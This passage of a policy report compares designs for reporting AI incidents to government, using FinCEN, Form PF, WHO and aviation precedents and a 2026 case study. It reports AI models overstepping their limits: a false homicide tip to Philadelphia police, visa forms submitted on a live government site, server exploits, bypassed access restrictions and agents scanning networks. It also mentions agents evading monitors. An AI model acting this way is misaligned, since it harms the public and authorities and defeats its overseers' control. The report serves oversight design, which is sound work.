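| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 99 | 990 | 9% |
| First screen, then a second review of everything flagged | 81 | about 25 | 77% |

The percentages look worse than the workload. The first screen produces about 11 alarms a week, which five or six analysts could handle if each alarm took one analyst two days to check. The 10 missed reports are more worrying, because they would sit unread in a government database. The OpenAI alert of 27 June, about agents scanning a network, could easily have been one of them. A second review would make the alarms more reliable but would miss another nine serious cases.

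This also affects how Congress should write a duty to respond. An official who had to answer all 10,000 reports individually would send about 27 letters a day, and most would soon be form letters. The office could realistically give reasoned answers to the 585 flagged reports and audit a random sample of the others to estimate how many serious ones it was missing. Developers could send minor near-misses as a quarterly list, which would show patterns without creating thousands of separate cases.

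Language models could cheaply do much of the first reading of reports. However, the office would then rely on a developer's model to judge reports about that developer or its competitors, so its staff would need to test the model on reports they already knew to be serious.

The cost depends heavily on the number of reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that their clearinghouse would need $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. Croxton and colleagues put the cost of their voluntary hub at $10 million to $25 million. By their figures, the cyber reporting programme had $73.9 million in fiscal 2024, before it could require anyone to report. A mandatory system that included near-misses would probably cost more than either AI proposal budgets for.

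### Suspicious activity reports

Financial crime reporting shows how a national recipient can be overloaded. Banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or certain other crimes. The report is normally due within 30 days of the bank noticing the suspicious facts. Casinos, brokers and other financial businesses have similar duties. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023, when it had roughly 300 employees.

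Incentives explain much of the volume. A bank can face a large penalty for missing reports. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. A bank faces almost no penalty for a pointless report, so its staff file whenever they are in doubt. An AI law that punished only missing reports would encourage developers to do the same.

Estimates of how much investigators use the reports differ widely. In a 2018 study of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, a median of 4% of the reports led law enforcement to contact the bank. That understates their use, since investigators can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank. Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators said that in about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024, the main subject appeared in a filing under the same law. But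 that figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions, and it does not show that the filing started the case.

The two figures are compatible if the database is more useful for investigating past events than for giving early warning. An investigator who already has a suspect can find years of relevant records, even if nobody read them when they arrived. An AI office could similarly use old reports to trace how an agent had learned to evade its monitors, which would be valuable but would not have stopped the agent.

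In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports. It found that large banks had kept moving money for clients they had themselves reported. The banks had met their duty to report, and FinCEN had no general duty to decide what should happen to each suspicious client. A developer could likewise report a dangerous agent and keep running it, unless the law required a pause after a report.

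### Form PF

Before 2008, American regulators knew little about how much hedge funds had borrowed or which banks were exposed to them. The Dodd-Frank Act therefore led to Form PF, a confidential filing for advisers that manage at least $150 million in private funds. Advisers file the form with the SEC, which can share the data with FSOC. Far fewer firms file Form PF than report to FinCEN, and they provide standard figures, so analysts can compare one fund with another.

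At first the information arrived too late to serve as a warning. Large hedge fund advisers filed quarterly, up to 60 days after the quarter ended. When hedge funds sold US government bonds heavily in March 2020, the forms describing the sales were months away. In 2023 the SEC added a faster report for emergencies. Since that December, advisers to large hedge funds have had to report certain events, including a loss of 20% of a fund's value over ten business days, as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

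This combination would suit AI quite well. Each developer could send a quarterly report with standard figures, such as how many agents it ran internally, how often they broke their limits and how long staff took to notice. Events on a separate list would require an urgent report. Analysts could notice if a developer's numbers doubled in a quarter, or if one company reported no near-misses while its competitors reported hundreds.

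The law would need to define carefully which companies must report. Archegos Capital Management, which collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion, did not have to file Form PF because it invested one family's money. An AI law that covered only companies selling models to the public could similarly miss a government contractor or a trading firm that trained its own models.

Form PF also shows that officials can weaken a reporting duty without repealing it. In 2024 the SEC and the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, approved more detailed questions for the form. They then postponed the compliance date three times in 2025.

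### China and the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations require every country to have a national office that WHO can reach at any time. When officials learn of an unusual outbreak, they must consider whether it seriously affects public health, is unexpected, could spread abroad or might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Countries must always notify WHO of cases of a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. When WHO learns of a possible emergency from another source, it can ask the country to verify the report, and the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

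WHO learned of the new coronavirus from other sources. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia with no known cause. WHO asked China for information on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, later than the rule allows. A scientific team in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before the authorities released it. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

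The 24-hour rule has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, the period begins when officials finish their assessment, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. An AI developer could delay its own deadline by spending weeks deciding whether an escape was "significant". A better rule would start the period at the first credible evidence and accept a short, provisional report. Second, WHO cannot punish a country for reporting late, and it depends on that country's cooperation to investigate.

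China had another reporting system even closer to the AI proposals. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, it built a national computer network that let hospitals report infections directly to disease control officials in Beijing. A New York Times investigation in March 2020 found that hospitals in Wuhan had instead deferred to local health officials, who withheld case information from the national system to avoid sending bad news. National officials learned about the outbreak only after other people leaked documents.

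A developer's managers could filter bad news in the same way. An AI law should therefore let engineers and outside testers report directly to the national recipient, without their company's approval. The recipient should also look for incidents itself, as WHO staff did when they found the Wuhan notice.

Some incidents would cross borders, and a direct line between Washington and Beijing could help each government find out whether an AI attack was deliberate. One national recipient on each side would make it clear who should answer. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A line for AI incidents could also go unanswered, probably when the two governments needed it most.

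### The hospital data dispute

In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government changed the national recipient for hospital data on the disease. Hospitals had been sending daily figures on patients and beds to a network run by the CDC. On 10 July the Health Department, which oversees the CDC, told them to stop using that network by 15 July and to report instead through their state or a private contractor, TeleTracking, which fed a database at the department.

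The department had a reasonable motive. It used the figures to distribute scarce supplies such as the antiviral drug remdesivir, and its officials said the CDC's system was too slow to add new questions. Critics feared that political appointees would control the numbers, especially after the CDC's public hospital data briefly disappeared from its website. Hospitals had only a few days to change their procedures. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer group that compiled national figures, warned later that month that the hospital data had become unreliable.

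The new system did improve. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, made reporting a condition of participation for hospitals, and by the end of the year the COVID Tracking Project considered the data good. Hospitals went back to reporting through the CDC's network in December 2022. The department may have been right about the old system's limits, but switching systems caused several weeks of bad data during a summer surge.

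A White House could easily try something similar with AI reports, especially if the original recipient was producing embarrassing figures. Congress could reduce the risk by naming the recipient in the statute and requiring any new system to run alongside the old one for, say, 60 days before replacing it. It could also give both the Commerce Department and CISA live access to the same reports, so that officials who needed the data for another purpose would not have to move it.

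### The fear of liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when staff noticed and what they did next. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. That risk is growing. California is already suing OpenAI, and Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to hold AI companies liable for their agents' hacks under computer crime law, FTC rules or new statutes.

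The choice of recipient affects this fear. NIST cannot fine companies, which is partly why Croxton and colleagues prefer it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has much more power. After the export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, a company might reasonably worry that reporting a weakness in its safeguards to the bureau would lead to the loss of its foreign customers. But that power would also let the bureau act on a serious report, whereas NIST would have to persuade someone else to act.

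Aviation dealt with this conflict by separating the recipient from the enforcer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to the agency that regulated them, so NASA began receiving the reports instead the next year. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Croxton and colleagues use this system as one of their models.

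The comparison with NASA's reporting system for pilots is limited because only a handful of companies train frontier models. NASA can hide who filed a report because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but the details of a serious AI incident would often reveal which company was involved. An AI office would therefore have to protect the contents of a report as well as the name on it.

Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest exempting reports from freedom of information requests and copying the protections in the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat data. That law's expiry date is a weakness, because a company's lawyers will hesitate to send a frank report if its protection could end before a lawsuit does. The law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and the following November industry groups were asking Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to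 renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

A strong objection to giving companies immunity for reporting is that a developer could injure someone and escape the consequences by filing a report. The 2022 cyber law offers a sensible compromise. Once its reporting rule takes effect, opponents will not be able to use the report itself as evidence in court, but they can still obtain the logs, emails and other records that the company would have kept anyway. Hugging Face could therefore sue over an attack on its servers, but could not use the attacker's report to the government as evidence. The protection should also depend on prompt reporting, so that a company cannot wait for a journalist to call before filing.

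Legal protection will not help with incidents that nobody has noticed. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer says the company detected this in late September and the police learned of it in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so even a 24-hour reporting deadline from discovery would have made little difference. CSET has recommended exploring automated collection of incident data. If monitoring software sent certain alerts directly to the national recipient, the recipient would not have to wait for a company's staff to notice an incident or its lawyers to approve a report. It would also receive many more false alarms, so automatic alerts should probably cover only a few severe events.

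### The five questions applied

A single national recipient makes it clearest who must receive the warning. The law should cover control incidents as the October guidance defines them, with urgent reports for escapes and quarterly lists for minor near-misses. Victims and employees should be able to report through the same channel. If Congress also required the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, as Kraprayoon and colleagues propose, the recipient would learn about some risks before any agent had misbehaved.

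The proposals are less specific about who must decide and by when. The recipient could assign each flagged report to a named official within 24 hours and require that official to accept it or explain why another agency should. The official would then have 72 hours to give a reasoned decision. Without such a rule, agencies that received the same report could each leave it to the others, as members of a stability council can.

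Most of these recipients could not order a developer to act on an incident. The simplest remedy would be to let them refer incidents directly to an official who has that power, such as the Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act. The law could also require developers to pause the agents involved until the official replied, which would give developers a reason to send a clear report quickly.

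If the recipient does nothing, the main risk is that nobody finds out. Moran's bill would help by sending the worst cases to Congress. An independent investigation agency, which CSET has also proposed, could go further by checking after every major incident whether the recipient had received an earlier report. The law could require the agency to publish what the recipient knew and when, with sensitive technical details removed.

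A reporting duty in statute would remain in force under a new president, but the next administration could still postpone the rules, move the database or leave the analysts' jobs unfilled. Companies would probably keep filing for a while because they would face penalties if they stopped. The government might then receive thousands of warnings a year and have very few analysts to read them.

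## Public registers of warnings

A government office could receive thousands of AI warnings a year and ignore most of them without anyone outside finding out. A public register would make this harder to hide by listing each warning's date, source and addressee, along with the addressee's response, so anyone could see which officials had not replied. Nobody appears to have proposed a complete register of this kind for AI. The closest existing equivalents are two databases of AI incidents, but these mainly record events after they happen, and no official is asked to account for them. Central banks and health agencies have published warnings for much longer, and their experience suggests that publicity alone rarely makes people act.

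### How a register would work

Each warning in a register needs to go to someone who can act on it. If someone publicly warns that AI agents may escape from their tests, nobody in particular has to respond. Each entry should therefore name one office, make one specific request and set a date for the reply. The register's staff would send the warning to that office, record when it arrived and publish the answer, or mark the entry as unanswered if none came. They could not punish the office, so they would rely on journalists, legislators and voters to read the list and ask questions.

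American transport safety already works roughly like this. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and sends recommendations to regulators and companies, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation that concerns the department. The board publishes the replies and grades them with labels such as "Open—Unacceptable Response". Recipients have adopted most of the board's recommendations.

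However, an addressee can go years without acting on a warning, despite a bad grade. In 1990 the National Transportation Safety Board put systems that automatically stop trains on its first list of most wanted improvements. Railways considered them too expensive, and federal regulators did not require them. Congress required them in October 2008, a month after a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people.

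### The nearest proposals

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who both worked on the National Security Council, made the best-known proposal for handling neglected warnings in their 2017 book *Warnings*. According to Garber's (2017) review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, they want a National Warning Office in the White House to be the government's focal point for identifying coming disasters. Clarke and Eddy studied experts who had foreseen disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and asked why officials had not listened. They also examined seven future dangers, including AI.

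Clarke and Eddy also list 24 factors for judging whether officials are about to miss a real warning. These include an expert with an off-putting personality and officials who lack the expertise to understand the data, have too many other problems, or each expect someone else to decide. Another is that the predicted event has never happened before, which is true of most of the worst AI scenarios.

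The office would help find warnings, but Garber mentions neither a public list nor a duty to reply. The White House would also be an awkward place to keep a register, because the staff would have to publish the president's own failures to answer. Clarke and Eddy warn officials against responding to a danger that calls for action by merely ordering more study. A register should therefore record separately whether the addressee has replied and whether they have acted.

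The AI proposals mostly concern collecting reports of incidents. Croxton and colleagues would give the public some access to their voluntary reporting hub, often in less detail than the government would see. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national database with mandatory reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons such as pathogens, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Reporting near-misses would stay voluntary. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has called for a government system that would investigate incidents, coordinate urgent responses and look for early signs of larger harm, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. All of these plans would give officials better evidence, but none centers on having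 a named official reply in public.

### Two databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is an open archive run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an entry to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between them, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Editors normally exclude forecasts, failed benchmarks and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. They can file a hazard that has not yet led to a qualifying event separately, as an "issue".

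The rule on near harm usually excludes events in which a built-in safeguard worked. If a robot moves dangerously, the event qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. An early-warning office would want to hear about both kinds of event. OpenAI's network-scanning alert of 27 June would probably have counted as an "issue" at most. The database also includes only publicly documented events, so its editors could not have known about the alert until OpenAI disclosed it.

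The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). It added another 148 between May and July, which took its numbering to 1618 (AI Incident Database, 2026). Atherton and McGregor caution that rich countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented, and that the database may miss harm inside private organisations. They advise against using the counts to compare companies' safety without knowing how much people use each company's products.

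The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. It defines a hazard as any event in which an AI system "could plausibly lead" to harm, which is closer to a warning signal. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and picks out events related to AI. Language models then sort these events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and write the summaries.

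The OECD says its monitor holds about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Help Net Security reported in *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* that the monitor recorded 435 in one month at the start of 2026. One recent entry is a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI over training data, which an official watching for dangerous models would not need to see. The OECD does not independently verify the articles the monitor draws on and acknowledges that they probably cover only some incidents.

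Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's monitor is designed to show when officials fail to respond to a warning. The AI Incident Database's guide has fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system, but none for an official who should act. The OECD's monitor normally attaches articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. News of a regulator's reply three months after a warning could therefore appear under a different entry.

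The AI Incident Database collects responses from companies, but they are optional. Its *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* invites companies to explain what happened and how they will prevent a recurrence. In one example, a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a California shopping centre in 2016. The company responded that its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident, but gave few details on prevention. A register that counted every reply as a success would have closed this case.

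### What central banks published

The Bank of England began publishing regular reports on financial stability in 1996, and by April 2007 it understood a good deal of what was about to go wrong. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2007) that month named six weaknesses, including low rewards for taking risk and rising company debt. The Bank explained that lenders who sold their loans on had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay, and that investors might rely too heavily on credit ratings. It had noticed trouble in American subprime mortgages and warned that similar problems in a bigger market could be more serious.

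Yet the Bank opened the overview by calling the British financial system "highly resilient". It also said that financial firms already knew about all six weaknesses. Less than five months later, customers queued to take their money out of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on borrowing from other institutions. The Bank had noticed this kind of dependence too. In *The Moment The Bank of England Predicted The Financial Crisis*, Conway credits it with spotting, more than a year before the markets froze, that British banks had lent £500 billion more than they held in deposits.

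The ESRB's public warnings name a country, but the Bank of England wrote for "financial firms, authorities overseas and the wider public", so nobody in particular had to reply. In its October report, the Bank of England (2007) recalled that some bankers among its contacts had privately agreed that risk was underpriced but had feared losing market share if they acted on this. An AI company that fears a less careful competitor is in much the same position. The warning was also too mild. Langton (2007) reported in *Repricing of risk tests resilience of financial system, Bank of England says* that John Gieve, the deputy governor, admitted that neither firms nor authorities had anticipated the "speed and ferocity" of the disruption.

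Two years later, Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, compared the Bank to a church whose congregation attends weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between (King 2009). He complained that the Bank could do little more than "issue sermons or organise burials", and doubted that warnings would work on people who were making large profits from the behaviour they were being warned about.

By 2011 about 80 central banks were issuing financial stability reports, so economists could test whether countries that published them had fewer crises. *Financial Stability Reports* (Čihák, Muñoz and colleagues, 2012), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compared 132 countries between 2000 and 2009. It used five measures of stability, including whether a country had a banking crisis, how strong its banks were and how sharply its share prices moved. It adjusted for growth, credit, bank funding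 and the quality of government, and for the fact that countries do not choose at random whether to publish.

Publishing a report made no clear difference, apart from weak evidence of slightly less volatile share prices. Iceland had published reports since 2000, but its three largest banks still collapsed in October 2008.

Čihák and colleagues then graded the reports of 44 countries from 1 to 4 for clarity, consistency and coverage. Countries with better reports had fewer banking crises, stronger banks and steadier share prices, but did no better on the other two measures, government finances and banks' risk of default. The grades changed little from year to year, so the finding rests mostly on differences between countries. A capable central bank may explain both a country's good reports and its safer banks. The researchers controlled for the general quality of government, but had no measure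 of how well each country managed risks to its financial system.

One of their criteria for consistency supports the idea of a register. Authors who identify a problem in one report should follow it up in the next or explain why they have not. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, goes further. Since 2010 its reports have included recommendations to banks and others and a review of what they did about earlier ones. Before the crisis, it had made the same mistake as the Bank of England by expressing concern about Swedish banks' lending in the Baltic states while calling the system stable.

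### Public warnings before COVID-19

ProMED, an email service and website run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, has circulated reports of unusual outbreaks since 1994. Late on 30 December 2019, its deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, posted a request for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. WHO's monitoring system picked up the post the next day. A small organisation had publicised the outbreak three weeks before Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, though Pollack did not ask any government to act.

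On 5 January 2020, WHO published its first entry on the COVID-19 outbreak in Disease Outbreak News, its public list. The entry reported 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill, and repeated a preliminary Chinese finding of no significant spread between people. It advised against restrictions on travel or trade with China. Entries normally cover the affected country's response and WHO's advice, but not what other governments have done with that advice. The January entry shows how a register can spread false reassurance from a source that has reasons to play down a danger. Editors should attribute each claim and keep asking for evidence after they publish it.

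A public score can also mislead. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit, rated 195 countries on their readiness for outbreaks and ranked the United States first, with 83.5 out of 100. President Trump held up the ranking at the February 2020 press conference where he put Mike Pence in charge of the COVID-19 response. More than a million Americans later died of the disease, at a far higher rate than people in New Zealand, which had ranked 35th.

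The 2019 Global Health Security Index did state that no country was fully prepared, and it ranked the United States 175th for access to healthcare. But its overall score mainly reflected laws, plans and facilities, and could not predict whether leaders would use them. Ranking agencies by the share of AI warnings they had answered would have the same flaw, because an agency could score well by replying to every warning without changing anything.

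### A sample entry

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filled in visa forms on a live government website. The entry below shows how a register could present the case. The facts come from Hoefer, but the addressee, request and deadline are illustrative because no law sets any of them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Warning | A model under test left its practice task and used a real government website |
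| Dates | Events in May and August 2026; public disclosure in October |
| Source | Anthropic, the developer |
| Evidence | When a practice form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications |
| Addressee | Emil Michael, who is designing the White House reporting channel |
| Request | Decide whether models under test may reach live government websites, and on what conditions |
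| Reply due | 30 days after the addressee confirms receipt |
| Response | The State Department said that it had processed none of the applications and that its systems were never compromised. The White House task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately |
| Status | Partly answered |

The two responses concern the damage and future reporting, but not the request. The editors would also have to decide whether that month's voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA counted as a response. Atherton and McGregor count a general policy announcement only if it is tied to the incident or to a defined group of incidents, so the guidance would probably not qualify. A congressional committee reading the entry could then see that no response to the request was recorded, and ask why.

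The row on confirmed receipt protects addressees from being blamed for ignoring a warning they never received. OpenAI's warning to Australia went to a general public inbox, and a message sent there may never reach the minister.

### Secrets, panic and weak entries

A register entry that explained how a model's safeguards fail could help attackers exploit the failure before the developer fixed it. Software security has a good compromise. Project Zero, a team of researchers at Google, privately tells a company about a flaw and normally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company it has told, which product is affected and when the 90 days end. Outsiders therefore know the deadline without learning how to exploit the flaw.

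An AI register could publish its entries in similar stages:

| When | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Within a week of sending the warning | The date, the addressee, the general type of danger and the date for a reply |
| On the reply date | The reply, redacted if necessary, or a note that none has come |
| After a fix, or after 90 days | The source and the evidence, unless an independent reviewer extends the delay |

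A public register should never include some details, such as a working method for making a pathogen. Whoever reviews the redactions must be independent of the developer and the addressee, because either could use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Too much redaction would defeat the register's purpose. California's anonymised annual totals, for example, will not let anyone check what happened to a particular warning.

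Publishing a warning can also cause a panic. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and customers withdrew about £1 billion the next day. The argument for secrecy is weaker for AI, because a loss of confidence can make a bank fail but a fall in a developer's shares does not make its model more dangerous. Financial motives could still distort the register. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, and an investor betting against a company's shares would have a reason to submit an alarming entry about it. The editors would need to check evidence before publishing and require submitters to declare financial interests.

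Fear of causing panic may make people who write warnings too timid. The Bank of England's reassuring first sentence is typical of what institutions write when they know investors are reading. A register could reduce this problem by publishing the original warning, or as much of it as is safe, instead of an agreed summary.

Weak entries are the most likely everyday problem. If the register received about 400 cases a month, as the OECD's monitor does, its readers would soon stop noticing unanswered ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure rules can produce information that isn't very useful, and recommended focusing on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. In the IMF findings, too, the quality of the reports seemed to matter more than their existence.

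A reasonable entry test would require each warning to describe a specific danger, give evidence that an outsider could examine, and name an addressee with the power to act. It should not require that harm has already occurred, because that would exclude the earliest and most useful warnings. Editors could merge similar warnings and publish their reasons for rejecting others. If they accepted about 50 a year, a congressional committee could realistically read them all.

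Companies would fear lawsuits more with a public register than with a confidential recipient. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that a company could use its participation as evidence that it had acted reasonably, but this would help only a company that had fixed the problem. A register should therefore supplement private reporting.

### The five questions applied

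A register would name who must receive each warning, but only after somebody had submitted it. Only OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board in May, so a public register could not have included it unless an employee came forward or a law required a report. The office that receives mandatory reports could pass the most serious ones to the register once it was safe.

The addressee would have to decide by the date in the entry, but this would be a legal duty only if Congress made it one, as it did for the Secretary of Transportation. As with a stability council, urgent cases would need an answer within days, probably before the public could see the full entry.

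The register's staff could not order anything. If the addressee also lacked the power to act, the staff should record that and send the warning to Congress. Such an entry could be quite valuable, because legislators would learn from it which law was missing.

A public register would let everyone see when the addressee of a warning did nothing. This is the design's main advantage, but it works only on officials who care what readers think. Congress could add a consequence by requiring an inspector general to investigate any serious warning still unanswered 30 days after its deadline. It should also put the register under a body that is unlikely to be an addressee, such as the Government Accountability Office.

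A register would be cheap to run, but small public services can still lack funds. In 2023 a group of ProMED's moderators stopped work over unpaid wages. Croxton and colleagues note that the two AI databases also depend on continued support from the organisations behind them. A register created by statute would be safer. A later administration could still stop updating it, but could not easily erase the old entries, because anyone could have downloaded a copy.

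## The designs compared on one incident

A register can list a warning only after somebody has noticed it, and most of the other designs have the same limit. This limit mattered in the summer of 2026, when an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and nobody at the company realised for ten weeks. The tip did no known harm, and an owner of AI warnings would spend most of its time on small, odd events like this.

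### The homicide tip and the visa forms

The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale for about nine months. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page for tips about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model filled in the page's form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

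The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). According to the police statement, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the company said it would publish an account on Friday, 9 October.

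That account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also covers other unintended actions, including a model exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and models working around restrictions to reach data that requires a fee. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed earlier in the year.

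The visa applications came to light at the same time. A test model had submitted one through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Anthropic told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application. The department processed none of them. Still, the May application was a warning signal, because Anthropic could have prevented the other 19 if someone there had spotted it and acted.

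### Discovery, notice and decision

Hoefer writes that the Philadelphia case involves at least three different clocks. One way to divide the time is by what somebody still had to do:

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: from the event until the developer notices it | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days |
| Notice: from discovery until the police hear of it | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days |
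| Decision: from notice until an official decides what must change | From 7 October | Two days to a general White House demand; no public decision on the tests themselves |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Discovery took 72 of the 81 days. Even if a federal office had owned AI warnings and required a report within 24 hours of discovery, and Anthropic had told the police at the same time, the police would have waited 73 days.

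The time from notice to decision is harder to measure, because several people responded and none of them had the job of deciding. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. On 9 October, the White House task force said that companies have a national security obligation to disclose and remedy such incidents, but it named no penalties (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

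The most concrete decision came from Anthropic, which cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That probably dealt with the immediate problem, but it applies only to Anthropic, which can reverse it. No official appears to have decided publicly whether other developers may let models under test use live government websites.

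In some other incidents, the longest delay came after discovery. OpenAI knew that its agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal but took a month to tell the government. OpenAI's staff had also discovered the agents misbehaving in the company's own network by 27 June, but decided to let the tests continue. Anthropic, as in the Philadelphia case, was slow to discover the problem. It found only in August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January.

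### What each design would have changed

Very few of the designs would have helped Anthropic find the tip sooner. The best candidate is a lead agency that sets minimum standards for monitoring and can inspect a developer's logs without notice. A company that expected inspections might have searched its records every week. A national recipient that received automatic alerts could also have heard of the tip quickly, but only if someone had set an alert for forms sent to the police.

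What Anthropic found depended on where it looked. On 30 July, twelve days after the false tip, it disclosed three break-ins it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan was for hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet, so it was not designed to find a model filling in forms during a different exercise. It also missed some hacking tests, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which is how it found the January break-in. A weekly council like Easterly's might have prompted wider searches, because members would have heard about one company's incidents and asked the others to check for similar ones.

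The other designs would have done little to help discover the incident. A preparedness office could have interviewed Anthropic's engineers every month, but they had nothing to tell it before 28 September. A stability council would have pooled what its member agencies knew, but the State Department had an incomplete visa form, the Philadelphia police had a message in a spam folder, and neither had an obvious reason to suspect an AI company. Hassabis's standards body would mainly have tested models before release, but Haiku 4.5 was already on sale.

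More of the designs could have shortened the nine days between discovery and notice. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would have expired on 1 October and the seven-day limit in Moran's reporting bill on 5 October, assuming that Anthropic understood what it had found on the day it found it. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, so Anthropic could have waited until 13 October, six days after it told the police. These deadlines are for telling a federal department, so the police would have benefited only if the department passed the report on or Anthropic told both at once. A preparedness office's contact list might have helped by giving the company someone to call in a city government.

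Probably none of these deadlines would have applied. The tip injured nobody, so it falls outside most of California's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York shares, and it does not fit the European definition of a serious incident either. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so the term might or might not cover the tip. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA comes closest to covering it, because it includes implicit limits among those an agent can break. Most people would say that inventing evidence for a murder inquiry breaks an implicit limit. Anthropic's lawyers could reply that the model did roughly what its instructions allowed and that a message in a spam folder is not "significant". A quarterly list of near-misses would be a sensible place for such a case, but it would not have got the news to Philadelphia any faster.

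Government ownership would have made the most difference after 7 October. The task force reacted in two days, impressively fast for a body Trump had announced that week, but it dealt with future disclosures in general. Easterly's accountable official would have had the case at the next weekly meeting. A preparedness plan could have specified what a developer must do when a model contacts a public authority under false pretences. A register would have recorded that nobody had ruled on live websites, although Anthropic made the facts public in two days without one. A stability council would have been the slowest, since FSOC's 90-day limit would have run until 5 January 2027.

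### The five questions side by side

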